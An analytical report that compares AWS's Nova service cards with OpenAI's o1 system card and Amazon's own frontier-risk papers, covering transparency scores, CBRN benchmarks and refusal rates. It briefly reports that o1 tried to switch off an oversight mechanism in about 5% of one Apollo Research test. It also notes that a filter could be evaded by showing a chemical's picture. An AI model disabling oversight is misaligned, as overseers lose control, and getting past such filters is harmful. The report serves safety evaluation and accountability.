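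AWS keeps some controls fixed for every customer, including those that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy. It presents these as examples, so there may be others. An applicant should ask AWS for the full list, and in particular ask whether the controls on CBRN content stay in place when a customer relaxes the safety or security settings.

The 90% figure also may not apply to an approved customer, because AWS probably measured it with the standard settings. Without separate results for the model and the filters, the customer can't estimate how far the rate would fall. It needs to repeat its safety tests with the new settings, including tests for kinds of harm it never meant to allow. For instance, a broadcaster that relaxes the limits on violence should check that the model still refuses to encourage self-harm.

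Customers who want stricter filtering can add Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a separate tool that blocks chosen topics, filters harmful content and redacts personal information. It can also check material that an agent collects from outside sources, which the first runtime filter may miss.

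## How full the card is beside frontier laboratories' system cards

AWS wrote its card to help customers use the Nova models. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI publish system cards, which report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. The purposes differ, but both kinds of document contain claims about safety, and a reader can judge the support for those claims by looking for six things:

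- Named tests: outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, or at least read its questions.
- Results by risk: a single average can hide a serious weakness, as it could with AWS's 90% harmlessness figure.
- Results before and after safeguards: these show how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the filters.
- Outside evaluators and their terms: an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish may have to keep bad news private.
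- Dangerous-capability tests: these measure whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which is a different question from how often it refuses rude requests.
- A release decision: the developer explains what result would have stopped the release and why the model passed.

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model, is a natural comparison because it came out on December 5, 2024, the day the Nova models launched on Bedrock. The Nova 2 Lite card of December 2025 and a 2025 paper by Amazon staff show how the company's practice has changed. In the paper, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues tested Nova Premier against the thresholds in Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework.

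The Nova column below covers the text that Stanford CRFM quoted in 2025 from the card for the first Nova models, and wording that AWS repeats in its other cards for text models.

| | Nova card | OpenAI's o1 system card | Krishna and colleagues on Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite card from AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tests | None known | Several, including StrongREJECT for jailbreaks and BBQ for bias | Several, including WMDP and ProtocolQA | Two public ones, without scores |
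| Results by risk | One average for harmful prompts | Refusals, jailbreaks, bias, hallucination and four severe risks | CBRN, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Harmful, toxic and biased content |
| Results before and after safeguards | No | Yes, for many severe-risk tests | No | No |
| Outside evaluators and their terms | Amazon named them to Stanford, without the terms | Apollo Research and METR, with their main findings | Nemesys Insights and METR, without the terms | Unnamed firms and academics |
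| Dangerous-capability tests | Probably a sentence on CBRN, without scores | Yes | Yes | A sentence on CBRN, without scores |
| Release decision | None known | Medium risk, which OpenAI's rules allowed | Safe for public release | None |

The o1 card is much fuller than either service card, and it includes findings that a company might prefer to leave out. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for CBRN weapons and for persuasion. In one test by Apollo Research, o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism about 5% of the time. Apollo published its own paper that month, which is better evidence of an evaluator's independence than a card listing the evaluator's name.

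In Amazon's defence, o1 was one of the strongest models of its day, and a weaker model raises fewer concerns. But a developer has to test a model to know that it is weak enough, and readers need to see the results before they can agree.

### The Transparency Index

The nearest thing to an outside review of the card is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. It is indirect evidence, because it assessed Nova Premier and drew on all of Amazon's public documents. Amazon scored 39 and came sixth. The average was just under 41, but IBM's 95 pulled it up, and the median company, OpenAI, scored 35.

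In Stanford CRFM's item-by-item scores, Amazon earned 6 of 34 points for disclosing how it built the model, 15 of 30 for the model and its release, and 18 of 36 for what happens after release. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got full marks for helping customers reduce risks, which is close to the purpose of a service card.

Amazon did less well on the safety items. It earned two of five points on risks, for listing the risks it considered and naming the parties it pays to evaluate them. It earned three of five on mitigations, for listing its safeguards, matching them to risks and describing how it protects the model from theft. It missed the points for publishing risk results, letting outsiders reproduce them and showing how much its safeguards help.

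The card came fairly close to the first of these. Amazon listed five groups of risk: frontier risks (such as CBRN), general safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. The scorers wanted figures for most of the groups. Amazon had them for only frontier risks and general safety, so one good fairness benchmark might have been enough.

Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic three points on risks and four on mitigations. Both companies had published risk results at release and measured the effect of their safeguards. Google earned one point on risks and two on mitigations. Amazon therefore scored below OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories best known for system cards, but above Google.

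The total score is a poor guide for someone who cares mainly about safety. Amazon scored four points higher than OpenAI overall but disclosed less about risk. The index also gives points for disclosing a practice whether or not the practice is good. For example, Amazon earned a point by stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with governments or AI safety institutes.

Companies that prepared their own reports for the index tended to score considerably higher. Amazon prepared one, while the index team had to assemble Anthropic's, so the seven-point gap between Anthropic's 46 and Amazon's 39 may understate the real difference. Amazon's score rose from 12 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, then fell to 39 in 2025, but its scores are hard to compare over time because only nine indicators stayed the same in the 2025 edition.

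The summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI among six companies that received no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Customers can choose a model without knowing its size, but outside researchers find it harder to put its test results in context.

### Amazon's case for its documentation

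The best argument for the card is that it is meant for different readers, since AWS announced the cards as a resource for customers. A company that wants to summarise invoices doesn't need a long section on virology. Amazon can cover severe risks in separate papers for specialists, as it has done since 2025.

Amazon can also cite the range of its testing. In the G7 report, it lists public and private benchmarks, tests that stand in for customers' uses, human evaluation, and manual and automated red teaming. It also mentions uplift studies, which test whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task.

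This division of labour is sensible, but it didn't exist when the card came out. Amazon's safety framework dates from 2025, and Krishna and colleagues call their paper the "first system-card-style disclosure" of Premier's performance against the framework's thresholds. In December 2024, a customer who wanted to know about severe risks could turn to the technical report, which described Amazon's red teaming but gave no success rates. For the first few months, Amazon had no fuller safety evaluation to point to if someone complained about the card.

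On Nova Pro's Bedrock page, AWS sends readers to the card for information about "model development and performance", so they can fairly expect it to include results as well as an overview of methods.

### What the later evaluations add about Nova Pro

Amazon has since filled part of the gap for Pro by using it as the baseline for newer models. Krishna and colleagues compared Pro with Premier on four benchmarks, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* added the virology test VCT in January 2026.

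| Benchmark | Task | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WMDP-Chem | 408 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on correcting an error in a laboratory procedure | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| BioLP-Bench | Open-ended questions on mistakes in laboratory protocols | 0.10 | 0.23 |
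| VCT | Expert-level virology | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Pro scored almost as high as Premier on hazardous science but much lower on laboratory procedures, which is mildly reassuring because making a weapon requires working procedures as well as facts. (The 2026 evaluation lists Pro's BioLP-Bench score as 0.11, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.) These benchmarks measure knowledge and skill, not how often Pro would refuse a dangerous request. Both evaluations also use Pro as the baseline rather than Micro or Lite.

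There is some unfavorable evidence on Premier's refusals. Nemesys Insights, a firm Amazon hired, chose 120 biology prompts to indicate whether the model could help with a weapon, and three experts blind-scored each response. Premier answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as "should definitely refuse". Krishna and colleagues report this as a 61% failure rate.

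That rate implies that 72 of the 120 prompts had the mark. If so, Premier answered 34 of the other 48, or 71%. It answered only a slightly smaller share of the prompts that worried the experts most, and with samples this small the difference could be due to chance.

The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, and Amazon declared the model safe for public release. The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Still, Nemesys's finding is far more informative than the "no indications" sentence in AWS's cards.

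In the 2026 evaluation, Nova 2 Lite scored 0.49 on ProtocolQA, 0.24 on BioLP-Bench and 0.29 on VCT. These scores nearly match Premier's, and the last two are about double Pro's. In the model's service card, AWS gives no scores and repeats the "no indications" sentence. A customer who read only the card would not know that Nova 2 Lite was better than Pro at these biology tasks.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* also describes a test with images. Experts collected pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals, classed each chemical as dangerous, safe or contested, and wrote accompanying prompts. The test is a sensible addition because a user might get past a filter that looks for words by showing the model a picture of a chemical instead of naming it. The original Lite and Pro also accept images, so a customer who works with chemicals may want to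 run a similar test.

The cyber results are harder to interpret. Krishna and colleagues used 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice target and recover a hidden string. They found that Premier showed more security knowledge than Pro but was no better at solving the challenges. In one example, though, a content filter stopped Premier before it could write the final attack. Testing with the filters on measures the product that customers buy, but it may understate what the model could do for someone who gets past them.

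Amazon told Stanford CRFM that Premier scored about 0.80 on a capture-the-flag benchmark. Amazon calls that benchmark proprietary, so it may not be the same 40 challenges. If it is, an unchanged solve rate would mean that Pro also solved about four in five, which would not suggest low risk.

Outside review was also uneven. Nemesys reviewed the CBRN work and METR reviewed the tests of automated AI research, but Amazon's own security teams ran the human tests of cyberattacks. Amazon told Stanford that Premier could understand the automated research tasks and start work on them, but that its final solutions either didn't work or performed poorly.

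### How the card format has changed

The Nova 2 Lite card gives three safety figures, all from private datasets. The model responded safely to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts, and 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that invited biased answers. That is up to about 128 unsafe responses on the first set, up to about 425 on the second, and about 59 on the third.

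The 98% isn't comparable with the earlier 90%, because AWS used different prompts and hasn't published either set, so the figures don't show that AWS cut unsafe responses by four-fifths. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of blunt requests but only 70% of disguised ones. The same model would score about 90% on a test where 30% of the requests were disguised, and about 98% on a test where only 3% were.

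Results can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The Nova models averaged over 90% on AWS's harmful prompts, but Premier directly answered 61% of the biology prompts that Nemesys's experts wanted it to refuse.

The older figure is also an average for several Nova models, while the new one is for a single model. AWS describes the 6,400 prompts as one of several private datasets, so the results on the others may have been worse. The toxicity figure is for the model's "end-to-end guardrails", which presumably include the runtime filters.

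The newer card, for Nova 2 Lite, has more safety figures than AWS seems to have published for the first Nova models. But outsiders can check less of it than of the May 2024 Titan card, which includes scores on public benchmarks such as BBQ and BoolQ. For Nova 2 Lite, AWS names two outside benchmarks, WildChat and "WMDT" (probably a mistake for WMDP), but reports no score on either.

The bias figure fills one of the gaps that lost Amazon a point in the Transparency Index. With it, Amazon has numbers for three of the five risk groups it listed for Premier. But the index requires developers to publish risk results when they release the model, and Amazon published its evaluation of severe risks the month after the card, so Nova 2 Lite might still not have earned the point under the 2025 rules.

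AWS has also begun to use the card for legal disclosures. The Nova 2 Lite card refers to the EU AI Act and gives copyright holders an address for complaints. AWS also publishes its training-data summary there, to which AIAL gave the two C+ grades. AIAL found that the summary mostly follows the standard template. Because the template is fixed, AIAL could score sections such as scraped data, user data and data processing separately, and readers can see which parts are thin. AWS's safety statements have no such template, so omissions are harder to spot.
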